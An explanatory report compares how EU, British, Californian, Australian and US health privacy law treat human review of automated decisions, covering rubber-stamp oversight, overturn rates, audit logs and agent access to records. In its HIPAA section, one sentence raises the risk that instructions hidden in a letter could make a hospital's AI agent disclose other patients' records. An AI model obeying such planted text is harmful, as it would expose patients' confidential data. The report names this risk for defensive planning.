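- a decision stops being automated once a person supervises it
- reviewers have real authority to disagree
- reviewers have practical means to override the software
- people and software together perform better than either alone
- explanations of the software's output improve oversight
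- human review can make up for a defective system

Poland's employment service shows how several of these conditions can fail at once. From 2014 to 2019 it used software to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to overrule the software. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

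The last three assumptions are that reviewers know what to do, can do it, and have "fitting intentions", meaning they try to protect the people affected. The EDPS illustrates the assumption about intentions with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019. Software compared tax data with the income that benefit recipients had reported, and the agency sent debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. They understood the task and had the power to stop a notice, at least in theory, but many processed notices without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

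The EDPS suggests that an organisation whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should presume that the system is automated and organise its oversight accordingly. This advice has no legal force, but it resembles the reasoning in SCHUFA, where the Court of Justice looked at how strongly lenders drew on the score.

Many of the proposed measures are ordinary good management. Reviewers should have enough time, expertise in the field, and training that includes real examples of the system's failures. They should not fear punishment for overruling the system. When something goes wrong, the organisation should look for the cause in the whole process before blaming the reviewer.

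Other measures are specific to automated decisions. Where time allows, reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the software's. Two people can assess an important case without knowing each other's conclusions. If neither sees the software's answer first, this avoids the problem with Uber's unanimity rule. Managers can also insert test cases with known errors. Airports do this with X-ray screeners by occasionally showing a fictional weapon on their screens and telling them immediately whether they spotted it.

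The EDPS also discusses sampling, in which staff check a selection of decisions after they take effect. It warns that harm may already have occurred by then and that nobody checks the decisions outside the sample. Sampling is a form of system supervision, so it does not change the legal status of individual decisions. If a lender's staff examine 10% of refusals a month later, every refusal was still solely automated when the lender sent it.

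### What a controller could show

In May 2026, the EDPS turned its analysis into a self-assessment list for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The checklist is not a formal compliance test, and it does not settle when the law requires oversight. The law firm DLA Piper still recommends it to other organisations, because the hard part is turning legal concepts into a process that people can carry out and prove.

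The table combines the checklist with the 2018 guidelines, the Spanish criteria and the lessons of the Uber case.

| What the controller needs to prove | Evidence it could show | What would weaken the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers are competent | Qualifications; training records, including exercises on known failures | A major software update since the last training |
| They see the relevant information | Copies of the review screen; logs of the documents they opened | A screen with only a score and a "confirm" button |
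| They have enough time | Limits on cases per shift; time spent on each case | Hundreds of confirmations an hour |
| They can overrule the software | A job description that states the power; an accessible override button; examples of its use | Managers who discourage or penalise overrides |
| They used their own judgement | Written reasons that refer to the facts of the case; notes of any contact with the person | The same sentence in every file |

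No authority demands every item. The last row is probably the most valuable, because it concerns the individual decision. Uber had protocols and a specialised team, but it lacked evidence of what the team had done about these particular drivers. A controller that records reasons only when a reviewer disagrees with the software will have the same problem, since nearly all complaints will concern cases where the reviewer agreed.

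The authorities have not set a minimum time per case, and it would be hard to choose one. The EDPS points out that confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. A few seconds might be enough for the first task, but would not be enough to review a cardiology referral with a ten-page history.

The EDPS recommends masking sensitive data on the reviewer's screen unless the review strictly requires it. A doctor checking a cardiology referral needs the heart tracing and the list of medicines, but may not need the notes from marriage counselling. Whoever designs the screen therefore has to decide in advance which data are relevant, and reviewers need a way to request more when that choice is wrong.

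It is cheaper to make these choices before a product launches. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many large technology companies, describes its approach in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). Companies can voluntarily discuss a planned product with the regulator so that it can identify significant risks before they start processing data. The report makes data protection observations on six subjects, including automated decision-making, but it spends only about a page on that subject, compared with about seven on the legal basis for using data. The Spanish criteria and the EDPS checklist give companies a more detailed standard for their reviewers.

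### Why an overturn rate proves little alone

The overturn rate is the share of the software's decisions that reviewers change. It is easy to calculate, and regulators are right to ask for it. But it combines the quality of the software with the quality of the review:

*overturn rate = (e × d) + ((1 − e) × f)*

Here *e* is the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, *d* is the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and *f* is the share of correct decisions that they wrongly change.

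The share of automated decisions that reviewers overturn doesn't show how many mistakes they miss. Suppose a bank's software refuses 1,000 loans and reviewers overturn 20 of the refusals, or 2%. If the software made 20 mistakes and the reviewers found them all, the review worked perfectly. If it made 100 mistakes and they found one in five, the bank's monthly report would show the same 2%, but 80 people would still have been wrongly refused.

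A high rate of overturned decisions is also hard to interpret, because reviewers may be correcting poor software or changing good decisions on a hunch. If a system needs frequent intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, the EDPS considers this a sign of a design problem and advises against putting the system into use until the problem is fixed. An organisation should therefore not set its reviewers a target for overturning decisions.

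The same difficulty arises with VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which the EDPS report uses as an example. An external audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. This could mean that the system is good or that the officers trust it too much. The figure justifies a closer look, particularly at cases where the recommendation was wrong.

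To separate the two explanations, the bank needs cases whose correct outcome it knows. It might add 50 deliberately wrong refusals to the reviewers' normal work, with safeguards so that no real applicant is affected. Catching 45 of them would show that the reviewers are reading the files, while catching only 10 would show that they are mostly confirming what they see. The bank could also give a random sample of cases to experienced staff who cannot see the software's conclusion, and compare their decisions with the originals. The sample must include approvals as well as refusals, or the bank will miss errors that favour applicants.

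Even then, the result describes reviewers in general. A high detection rate makes it more credible that an officer examined a particular applicant's file, but the applicant can still cite the log if it shows that the officer spent two seconds on the file.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates human oversight through how a system is designed and which staff are chosen to oversee it. These rules apply to AI systems the act classifies as high-risk, including many that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness, price health insurance or determine access to public health services.

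Article 14 applies to the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, which the article specifically mentions. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely.

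Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. These logs could help to prove, for the purposes of the GDPR, what a reviewer did.

Complying with either the AI Act or the GDPR does not guarantee complying with the other. A lender could buy a well-designed system, appoint trained officers and satisfy the AI Act's oversight articles, yet breach Article 22 of the GDPR because the officers confirm refusals without reading them. The AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each output before it takes effect. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, where two people must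 separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border uses are exempt from this rule. The GDPR's test also applies to systems that are not AI, such as a simple spreadsheet formula that decides who gets a loan.

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act gives much detail about the quality of oversight. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, criticises both for this and for how they fit human overseers into an organisation's governance. Article 26 of the AI Act supports her criticism. It requires "necessary" competence and support but sets no limit on how many cases one person may handle in a day. Caseload was one of the problems in the Polish employment service.

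The act's high-risk rules will apply later than originally planned. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes the act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of regulated products, such as many medical devices. The GDPR's requirements already apply.

### The 2027 checks on recruitment

Regulators will probably look closely at employers' reviews next. On 11 November 2026, the European Data Protection Board announced that its sixth coordinated enforcement action, in which national authorities look into the same issue together, will cover automated decision-making in recruitment (*EDPB adopts statement on review of the Republic of Korea adequacy*). The action will begin during 2027, and national authorities can choose whether to take part.

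The authorities will focus on tools that screen candidates, with or without AI, and will look at compliance with Article 22 of the GDPR and the related right of access. Since the AI Act's high-risk rules will not apply to recruitment until December 2027, they will have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

A ranking can eliminate applicants before a recruiter chooses whom to hire, so many employers will not account for these rejections when they answer that a recruiter makes every hiring decision. To show that recruiters review these rejections, an employer will need records of recruiters reading low-ranked applications and sometimes inviting the applicants to an interview.

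## How do the newer rules in Britain, California and Australia differ?

Britain now lets software alone make most significant decisions about people, provided anyone affected can have a person review the outcome. California will require businesses to notify people in advance and offer them either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human reviewer. Australia will require organisations to disclose that software helps make decisions, but not to have a person review any of them. All these rules are more permissive than Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, except that Britain has kept tight limits on automated decisions that use health data.

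### Britain's Articles 22A to 22D

On 5 February 2026, section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles. Unlike the EU's version, the new law defines a solely automated decision. Under Article 22A, it is one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict aspects of a person, such as reliability.

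Under Article 22C, a controller that makes significant decisions by software alone must give people information about those decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* (2026) describes the change as a move from prohibition with exceptions to permission with safeguards. A British bank can now rely on its own legitimate interests to refuse loans automatically, whereas a bank in Frankfurt still needs one of Article 22's three exceptions.

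Article 22B forbids solely automated decisions that use "recognised legitimate interests" as their legal basis. These are purposes on a list approved by Parliament, such as preventing crime, for which an organisation does not have to weigh its purpose against people's rights.

Article 22D lets ministers decide by regulation whether a particular kind of human involvement counts as meaningful, and add safeguards. Parliament must approve such regulations, but it can only accept or reject them whole, and it very rarely rejects any. A future government could therefore declare a quick on-screen confirmation meaningful, and everyone whose case went through that process would lose the Article 22C safeguards.

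The act already uses a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision, so an opportunity that nobody takes is apparently enough to keep a decision out of that category. Under the UK GDPR, someone must actually take part.

### The regulator's draft guidance

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, published draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) on 31 March 2026. In one part, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), it advises that a reviewer should:

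- assess the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

Most of this matches the EU's 2018 guidelines, but the ICO is more explicit about timing and coverage. The review must come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, and reviewers should meet the criteria every time. Spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unchecked. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement in its decisions.

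In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has often arrived late. The HR manager reviews the data and then decides to issue a warning, so the decision has meaningful human involvement. In another, a bank's software sets credit limits from customers' spending and repayment history. Those decisions are solely automated because a person looks at a case only if the customer objects.

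The ICO also distinguishes making a decision from mechanically applying a rule. A shop that accepts only certain payment cards has made its decision in advance, and the till applies it. A lettings platform that assesses a prospective tenant's rental history and payment behaviour, however, is making a decision about that person. The distinction makes sense for payment cards but is awkward when a human-made rule depends on personal circumstances. For example, a clinic might program its software to refuse everyone over 70, a rule as simple as the one about cards but one that could keep a patient from treatment.

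A second part of the draft, ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), distinguishes human involvement, which comes before a decision, from human intervention, which comes after it. The person who intervenes needs much the same authority and training as the person involved before the decision, and must also consider any new evidence from the person affected. The time limits for acting on a request are the same as in the EU.

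The safeguards include an explanation of the individual decision, and a general privacy notice is not enough. The ICO suggests that a loan applicant might need to know what data the lender used, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system identified. It advises organisations to look for a fault in the system if reviewers regularly change decisions after complaints.

The ICO's final ADM guidance is late. Hogan Lovells expected it in the summer of 2026, but the ICO moved the date to "Winter 2026" in *Technology*, its list of guidance in preparation. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the regulator's report on online advertising, still described the guidance as forthcoming on 13 November. By then an Information Commission had replaced the ICO as the regulator's legal form, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026).

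Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require Britain's regulator to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The code should follow in 2027. Courts will have to take it into account where it is relevant, which gives it more weight than guidance. Organisations that breach the new articles already face fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

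### Health data in Britain

Article 22B forbids solely automated significant decisions that use any special category data, unless one of two conditions is met. The first is explicit consent. The second is that a substantial public interest justifies using the data, and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. British law lists 23 such interests, including preventing fraud and some insurance purposes. Ordinary medical care is not on the list, so British hospitals face the same obstacle as those in the EU.

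The consent condition requires the decision to rest "entirely" on data to which the person has explicitly consented. On a literal reading, a clinic that combines a patient's medical answers with her payment history needs her explicit consent for both.

The ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026) is more flexible about legal authority than EU law. The ICO does not expect a statute to mention automation, and a general statutory or common law power may be enough if automation is the most reasonable and proportionate way to use it. The EU's equivalent exception requires a law that authorises the automated decision itself. A British public body that can also show a substantial public interest may therefore be able to automate a decision that its German counterpart could not without new legislation.

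Inferences about health can also count as health data. Under the ICO's approach, this depends on whether the organisation intends to infer something about a person's health or treats the person differently because of such an inference, not on whether the inference is correct. The British restriction might not apply to a lender whose model gives weight to pharmacy purchases if nobody intended it to identify illness. That lender would face more legal risk in the EU, following the Court of Justice's ruling on online pharmacy orders.

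### When an official signs the decision

The Article 22C safeguards do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. If a council's software recommends ending a disabled tenant's housing support, and an official reads the file, agrees and signs the letter, the tenant has no right under Article 22C to an explanation or a further review. A signature alone should not count as meaningful involvement, but the tenant may struggle to prove that the official did nothing more.

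Public law gives the tenant another argument. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, a minister had ordered a council to carry out a plan to end selection in its schools. The House of Lords ruled against him because he lacked adequate grounds for finding that the council was acting unreasonably. Lord Diplock held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and "take reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information". The official deciding the tenant's case has the same duty, whatever software she uses. If the software leaves out the cost of the tenant's care and the official did not try to find out what information it used, the tenant can argue that the official did not inquire properly.

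The argument is sound in principle, but courts give public bodies considerable latitude. In a 2014 dispute over where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that it should intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought the authority's inquiries sufficient. An official who had read the tenant's file and the software's test results would probably meet that standard. Equality law can be stricter. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty, partly because it had never checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex.

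Judicial review is also a slow substitute for Article 22C. The tenant must bring the claim promptly, normally within three months, and if it succeeds, the council usually only has to decide again. The *Tameside* duty does not generally bind private companies, so if a bank officer refuses an applicant after a cursory look, the applicant must instead prove that the officer's involvement was not meaningful.

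### California's opt-out and appeal

The California Privacy Protection Agency won final approval for its regulations on 22 September 2025. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decision-making technology. The regulations apply only to organisations that the California Consumer Privacy Act covers, which are mostly larger for-profit businesses and firms that trade in personal data.

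California's regulations apply when a business uses automated decision-making technology to make a significant decision, such as one about loans, housing, education, jobs, pay, or the provision or denial of healthcare services (Bass, Berry & Sims, *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*). Advertising alone does not count. The technology must replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement.

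Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, quotes the definition of that involvement. A human reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

California wrote this test into binding regulations, while the detail of the British test is still in draft guidance. California's requirement to consider other relevant information resembles the EU's 2018 guidelines. Its definition does not mention time or workload, although reviewers need time to read a file before they can analyse it.

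If the reviewer meets all three conditions, the decision falls outside these rules (Manatt, *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*), and the business owes the applicant no special notice or appeal. The agency's formal proposal of November 2024 also covered technology that substantially helped a person decide. Business groups objected, including the state's chamber of commerce, which argued among other things that the draft conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions (CalChamber, 2025). The agency narrowed the definition in May 2025. Some respondents still considered the new definition too broad, but the agency disagreed and kept it, according to its published replies to comments (California Privacy Protection Agency, *FSOR Appendix B*).

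A business covered by the rules must notify people before it uses the technology. According to the National Law Review, the notice must include the purpose, the categories of data, how much the output influences the decision and what happens if the person opts out. The business must offer at least two ways to opt out, such as an online form and a phone number. People can also ask afterwards how the technology reached its result.

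Under the main exception to the opt-out, a business does not have to offer one if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can reverse the decision, according to the employment law firm Ogletree. The business chooses which to offer. This matters for Min's argument that privacy law's rules on automated decisions protect self-determination, because a person who can only appeal cannot avoid the software and can object only after it has refused her. Most businesses will probably prefer appeals, since they can then automate every case and have people read only the disputed ones.

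The California Consumer Privacy Act does not cover protected health information that a covered entity or business associate collects under HIPAA, or medical information that California's medical confidentiality law governs. Most clinics can therefore let software make decisions using patient records without offering the new notice, opt-out or appeal, even though the list of significant decisions includes healthcare services. The exemption depends on the data as well as the organisation. The regulations can apply if a for-profit hospital uses software to reject applications for nursing jobs, because the applications are not patient records.

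### Australia's disclosure duty

Australia's rule takes effect on 10 December 2026. It adds paragraphs 1.7 to 1.9 to the first of the Australian Privacy Principles, which bind federal agencies, larger businesses and private health providers of any size. Corrs' *Automated decision making* sets out three conditions:

- An organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it.
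- The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect a person's rights or interests.
- The program uses personal information about that person.

When all three apply, the organisation's privacy policy must describe the kinds of information the programs use and the kinds of decisions involved. It must distinguish decisions that programs make alone from those they help a person make. The duty covers every relevant decision from 10 December, even if the organisation collected the data years earlier (Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act*). The organisation does not have to publish its source code.

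Australia's rule has a broad scope. The law firm Thomsons points out in *Opening the black box* that even a spreadsheet formula can count as a computer program. More importantly, adding a human reviewer does not remove the duty if the program still contributes substantially and directly to the decision. Under the EU, British and Californian rules, meaningful human involvement takes an organisation outside the regime, which gives it a reason to exaggerate what its reviewers do. An Australian organisation gains much less by exaggerating.

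The rule does little for the person affected. Sprintlaw's *Automated Decision Making* notes that it does not ban automation. Nor does it require a review, an appeal or an explanation of any individual decision. A refused applicant may learn from the privacy policy that software helps to decide applications, but not why hers was refused.

The phrase "substantially and directly related" will cause most of the difficulty. In May 2026 the Australian regulator, the OAIC, published its *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) to gather views on how to interpret the duty, including what it means to have "arranged for" a program and how much detail to disclose. One of its fictional edge cases is a discriminatory job advertisement that software targets at particular people. Someone who never sees the advertisement may lose an opportunity without knowing there was a decision to ask about.

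### One refusal under four laws

Suppose a private clinic sells heart scans online. A woman answers questions about her medical history, and the clinic's software refuses her because it misinterprets an old fainting episode. Nobody at the clinic reads her answers. The refusal counts as significant under all four sets of rules because it affects her access to medical care.

| Place | May software refuse her alone? | What can she obtain afterwards? | What if a clinician properly reviews her answers first? |
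|---|---|---|---|
| EU | In practice, only with her explicit consent | Human intervention on request, and an explanation if she asks for access | Article 22 no longer applies |
| Britain | In practice, only with her explicit consent | An explanation of the decision, and human intervention on request | Articles 22B and 22C no longer apply |
| California | Yes, as far as the privacy regulations are concerned, because they exempt the clinic's medical records | Nothing under those regulations | No change |
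| Australia | Yes | A general description in the privacy policy | The clinic must still disclose the software's role if it is substantial |

Britain and the EU reach almost the same result because the case involves health data. They differ if the clinic offers payment by instalments and its software refuses her only because of a low credit score. In London, the clinic can rely on its legitimate interests and offer a review afterwards, whereas in Berlin it needs an Article 22 exception before it may automate the refusal.

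In California, the result depends on who sells the programme. Suppose a fitness company outside both medical privacy laws sells a heart-health programme, and its software rejects her after a similar questionnaire. If the company is large enough and the programme counts as a healthcare service, it must notify her in advance and offer an opt-out or a human appeal. She could then be better protected as a customer of the fitness company than as a patient of the clinic, at least under privacy law. In Sydney, neither business would have to offer her a review.

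### Does review afterwards protect people well enough?

In its draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO says that software can decide faster, apply the same policy to everyone and detect more fraud. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions estimates that its systems for detecting fraud in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. This estimate is weaker evidence for solely automated decisions than it appears, because a system can flag a suspicious claim and leave the decision to an official.

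Clearer permission could also encourage companies to use automated decision-making (ADM). Only 1% of British businesses that handle digital personal data reported using ADM in 2024, although 10% of large ones did. Regulatory compliance was one of the main barriers to adopting AI among larger firms, cited by 34%. A bank that is allowed to automate openly also has less reason to pay someone just to click "confirm", and can give applicants who object a reviewer with time to read their files.

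The main argument against the British approach is that it relies on people to object. Suppose software refuses 10,000 applicants, 500 of them wrongly, and one in ten of all those refused asks for a review. Even if reviewers find every mistake in those 1,000 files, they will correct only about 50 of the 500 wrongful refusals. If reviewers instead checked all 10,000 refusals in advance and noticed only one mistake in five, they would correct 100. Review on request finds far more mistakes per hour of work, but it can leave more people with the wrong decision. The result depends on how many people object and how carefully reviewers read, and both vary greatly between services.

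Organisations may also misjudge which rules apply to them. The ICO's impact assessment cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs. But Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision making mean* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those automating recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. An employer that believes a recruiter makes its decisions will not tell rejected candidates they can ask for human intervention.

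In a government survey that the ICO cites, 91% of British adults had concerns about computers making important decisions about them without human involvement. This does not show that people want someone to check every loan application, particularly if they would have to wait a week for an answer.

The British approach is easiest to defend when a mistake does little harm and the organisation can reverse it quickly. It is harder to defend when someone could lose a flat or a course of treatment while waiting a month for a reply. Ministers could reduce that problem without restoring the old prohibition by using Article 22D to set shorter deadlines for human intervention.

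## Does HIPAA require a person to review what software does with medical records?

HIPAA does not require a person to check each thing that software does with a medical record, and it has no general rule against automated decisions. It regulates who may access, use and disclose protected health information (PHI). The work it creates for people is mostly supervising systems, such as by analysing risks and reviewing logs. It leaves only a few decisions to people, such as whether to deny patients access to their own records because reading them could endanger someone.

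Under HIPAA, a hospital in Boston may let software alone choose which patients to invite to a diabetes programme. Using their records for this counts as treatment or as part of running the hospital, and neither needs the patients' permission. To do the same, a hospital in Berlin would need patients' explicit consent or a law allowing it if the choice significantly affected their access to care. HIPAA also lets insurers use records to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary, but other rules determine when a clinician must make that judgement.

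### Risk analysis, logs and evaluation

Most of the human work that HIPAA requires comes from the Security Rule, which protects PHI in electronic form. The rule, published in the eCFR as *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, applies to both covered entities and business associates, so a company that runs a software agent for a hospital has its own duties. Each organisation must name a security official who is responsible for its policies and procedures.

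The organisation must carry out an "accurate and thorough" analysis of the risks to its electronic PHI and reduce those risks to a reasonable level. Suppose a hospital installs an agent that reads letters from other clinics and updates patients' medication lists. The analysis should cover which records the agent can open, what it can change and where its supplier keeps the data. It should also consider whether someone could hide instructions in a letter to make the agent disclose other patients' records. The rule doesn't name these risks, but they all threaten the confidentiality or integrity of the data.

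The hospital may give access only to people and "software programs" to which it has granted access rights, so the agent needs its own access rights. The rule also requires a unique name or number for each user, but it defines a user as "a person or entity with authorized access", so it is unclear whether software counts. The hospital should give the agent a separate account anyway. If the agent uses a nurse's login, the log will record its changes as hers, and nobody will be able to tell later which of them altered a medication list.

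The hospital must have tools or procedures, called audit controls, that "record and examine activity" in its systems. It must also regularly review records such as audit logs and access reports. The rule does not define "regularly" or specify who does the reviewing. The hospital can consider its size, its costs and the likely risks, and can use software to search the logs for anything suspicious. It must also respond to any security incident, limit the harm and document what happened, so in practice someone has to investigate.

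Hospitals developed their log reviews mainly to catch staff who misuse their access. A clerk who opens 400 files in one night looks suspicious, but an agent might open 400 files in a minute in its normal work. A more useful check for the agent is whether each access matches a task, such as handling a letter that arrived that day. The hospital can do this only if the log records the task as well as the file.

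The organisation must also evaluate its security periodically, and when changes in its operations or environment affect security. Letting an agent write to records it could previously only read is plainly such a change. A new version of the underlying AI model may be one too, but the hospital might not hear about it unless its contract requires the supplier to give notice. The hospital can do the evaluation itself or hire an outside assessor, and some suppliers offer a SOC 2 report that also covers HIPAA's requirements.

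Risk analysis, log review and unique user identification are mandatory. Other measures are "addressable", meaning an organisation may use an equivalent measure, or none, if it documents why the listed one would be unreasonable. One addressable measure is to authorise or supervise staff who work with electronic PHI. It applies only to "workforce members", so it does not require anyone to supervise a software agent.

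### Permission and accuracy

The Security Rule mainly concerns whether a person or program had permission to act. It defines integrity to mean that nobody has altered or destroyed data "in an unauthorized manner". If the hospital's agent misreads 5 mg as 50 mg and enters the wrong dose, it has made an authorised change. A lawyer could argue that a false dose is an "improper alteration", which the rule also requires organisations to prevent. But an employee who reviews the access log will see only that an approved account updated a record it was allowed to update. To find the mistake, someone would have to compare the medication list with the letter, and the rule does not clearly require that.

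Under the Privacy Rule, patients who find an error can ask a hospital to amend their records. The hospital has 60 days to act, with one possible extension of 30 days, and may refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete. The patient can then add a statement of disagreement. HIPAA does not specify who must consider the request, so making one does not guarantee that a person will review it.

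### How much of a record software may read

Under the minimum necessary standard, organisations must make reasonable efforts to limit the PHI they use, disclose or request to what the purpose requires. According to the eCFR, a covered entity must identify which members of its workforce need access to PHI, which categories they need and under what conditions. Software is not part of the workforce, but the general duty applies to everything the organisation does with PHI, so it is sensible to define each program's access in the same way. A billing program needs dates, procedures and diagnosis codes, but will rarely need a psychiatrist's notes.

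An organisation may not use an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify doing so. This constrains agents, because the easiest way to build one is to give it the whole record and let the model find the relevant parts. A hospital would struggle to justify doing this for an agent that sends appointment reminders.

HIPAA's minimum necessary standard does not apply when a health care provider requests or receives protected health information for treatment. A cardiologist's software agent can therefore request a patient's full history from another hospital. The exemption does not include uses within a hospital, so a hospital should still limit which records its own treatment agents can open. An agent that checks for dangerous drug combinations may need most of a patient's history, so its limit can be broad.

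For routine disclosures, the organisation can write a standard protocol and let software follow it. For unusual ones, such as a device maker's request for data about a faulty implant, it must develop criteria and review each request "on an individual basis". The text does not state that a person must do the review. Software that applied the criteria to each request might comply, but the organisation would have few past cases to test it on, so having a person read these requests would be safer.

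Agents that arrange care will soon have clearer permission to share data outside the health system. HHS published changes to the Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026, and organisations must comply by 19 July 2027. The new text expressly permits disclosures to social services agencies and community organisations to coordinate an individual patient's care (Hellman, 2026, *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*). The minimum necessary standard still applies. If an agent arranges meals for a patient who is leaving hospital, the charity that delivers them will need her address and diet, but probably not her diagnosis.

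### When a hospital refuses to show patients their records

Patients generally have a right to see and copy their own records. A hospital may refuse if a licensed health care professional has determined that access is reasonably likely to endanger the life or physical safety of the patient or someone else. Such a professional must also make the decision if the hospital refuses because access could substantially harm another person mentioned in the record, or because a patient's guardian is asking and access could cause substantial harm.

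The patient can then ask for a review by another licensed professional who took no part in the refusal. The hospital must follow the reviewer's decision. HIPAA thus requires a qualified person to review these refusals before they are made, and a different one to review them afterward if the patient asks.

In guidance from 2008 that is still on its website, HHS says that "computer logic cannot be a substitute for professional judgment" in these cases, so organisations may not automate either decision. Improvements in AI since then do not change this, because the regulation requires a licensed professional and software does not hold a professional licence. A hospital could probably still use software to flag worrying passages, provided that the professional reads them and makes the decision.

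The same guidance allows software to withhold some material automatically. For example, patients have no right under HIPAA to see psychotherapy notes, so a hospital can exclude these notes from every patient's online account without deciding case by case.

Few patients will ever need these human reviews. In separate guidance, HHS expects hospitals to refuse access on grounds of danger only in "extremely rare circumstances", and the possibility of harm alone is not enough. These provisions also generally don't require a person to be involved when a hospital grants access. The new Privacy Rule will cut the deadline for acting on a request from 30 days to 15, with one possible extension of up to 30 days. The shorter deadline will make automatic release more attractive and leave professionals less time to consider refusals.

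Some parents' requests for a child's records are an exception. A parent usually acts for a child under HIPAA, but not, for example, when a teenager may lawfully consent to the treatment alone. If state law does not settle whether the parent may see the records of that treatment, a licensed professional must make the decision, even if it is to grant access.

### De-identification and research

HIPAA does not restrict the use of health data that no longer identify anyone, so companies often remove identifying details before training AI models on medical records. They can do this in two ways. Under the statistical method, a person with suitable knowledge and experience determines that there is only a "very small" risk that a recipient could identify a patient, even by combining the data with other available information. This expert assesses the data and the method and must document the analysis,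 but does not have to read every record.

The alternative is to remove 18 types of identifier, including names, telephone numbers and all dates more precise than a year. Software can do this without an expert, although the organisation must not actually know that someone could identify a patient from what remains. Free-text notes are harder to de-identify because a program might delete a patient's name but leave a sentence describing her as the mayor of a particular town. That description would probably count as a unique identifying characteristic, which is also on the list, so the note would still be PHI. HIPAA does not require anyone to check a sample of the notes, but a careful organisation would.

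Researchers normally need patients' written permission to use identifiable records. An institutional review board, the usual ethics committee for research, or a privacy board can waive this requirement. A privacy board must include at least one member with no ties to the hospital or the sponsor, and nobody with a conflict of interest may take part in the review. Before it waives permission, the board must find that:

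- the use of the records poses no more than a minimal risk to patients' privacy
- the researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver
- they could not practicably do it without the identifiable records

To show minimal risk, the researchers must have plans to protect the identifiers and to destroy them as soon as possible, and must promise in writing not to reuse the data improperly. The privacy board normally decides by majority vote at a meeting, but its chair may approve a study alone if the privacy risk is minimal. Since every waiver requires a finding of minimal risk, the chair could approve nearly all of them alone.

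A board's single approval may cover a project in which software reads 200,000 records, and nobody has to approve each reading. A hospital may not need the board's approval if it uses the records to improve its own services, because HIPAA treats that as part of running the hospital unless the main purpose is to produce knowledge that others can apply.

### The proposed Security Rule

In January 2025, HHS proposed a major revision of the Security Rule. Organisations would have to keep a written inventory of their technology, audit their own compliance every year and treat most "addressable" measures as mandatory. According to Bradley's *AI Meets HIPAA Security*, the inventory would have to identify AI that interacts with electronic PHI, and HHS states that the Security Rule protects electronic PHI in a model's training data. HHS also expects the risk analysis for an AI tool to consider how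 much PHI the tool can access and who receives its output.

The inventory would be useful because a hospital cannot supervise an agent that a department has installed without telling anyone. But the proposal would not require a person to approve an agent's changes to a record.

The proposed rule does include a human check on suppliers. Each year, business associates would have to give covered entities a written analysis of their technical safeguards by someone with appropriate knowledge and experience, and certify that they comply (Foley & Lardner, 2025). A hospital that delegated its compliance work to a supplier would remain liable for it. HHS also invited comments on AI and other new technologies, so it may not have settled its approach to them.

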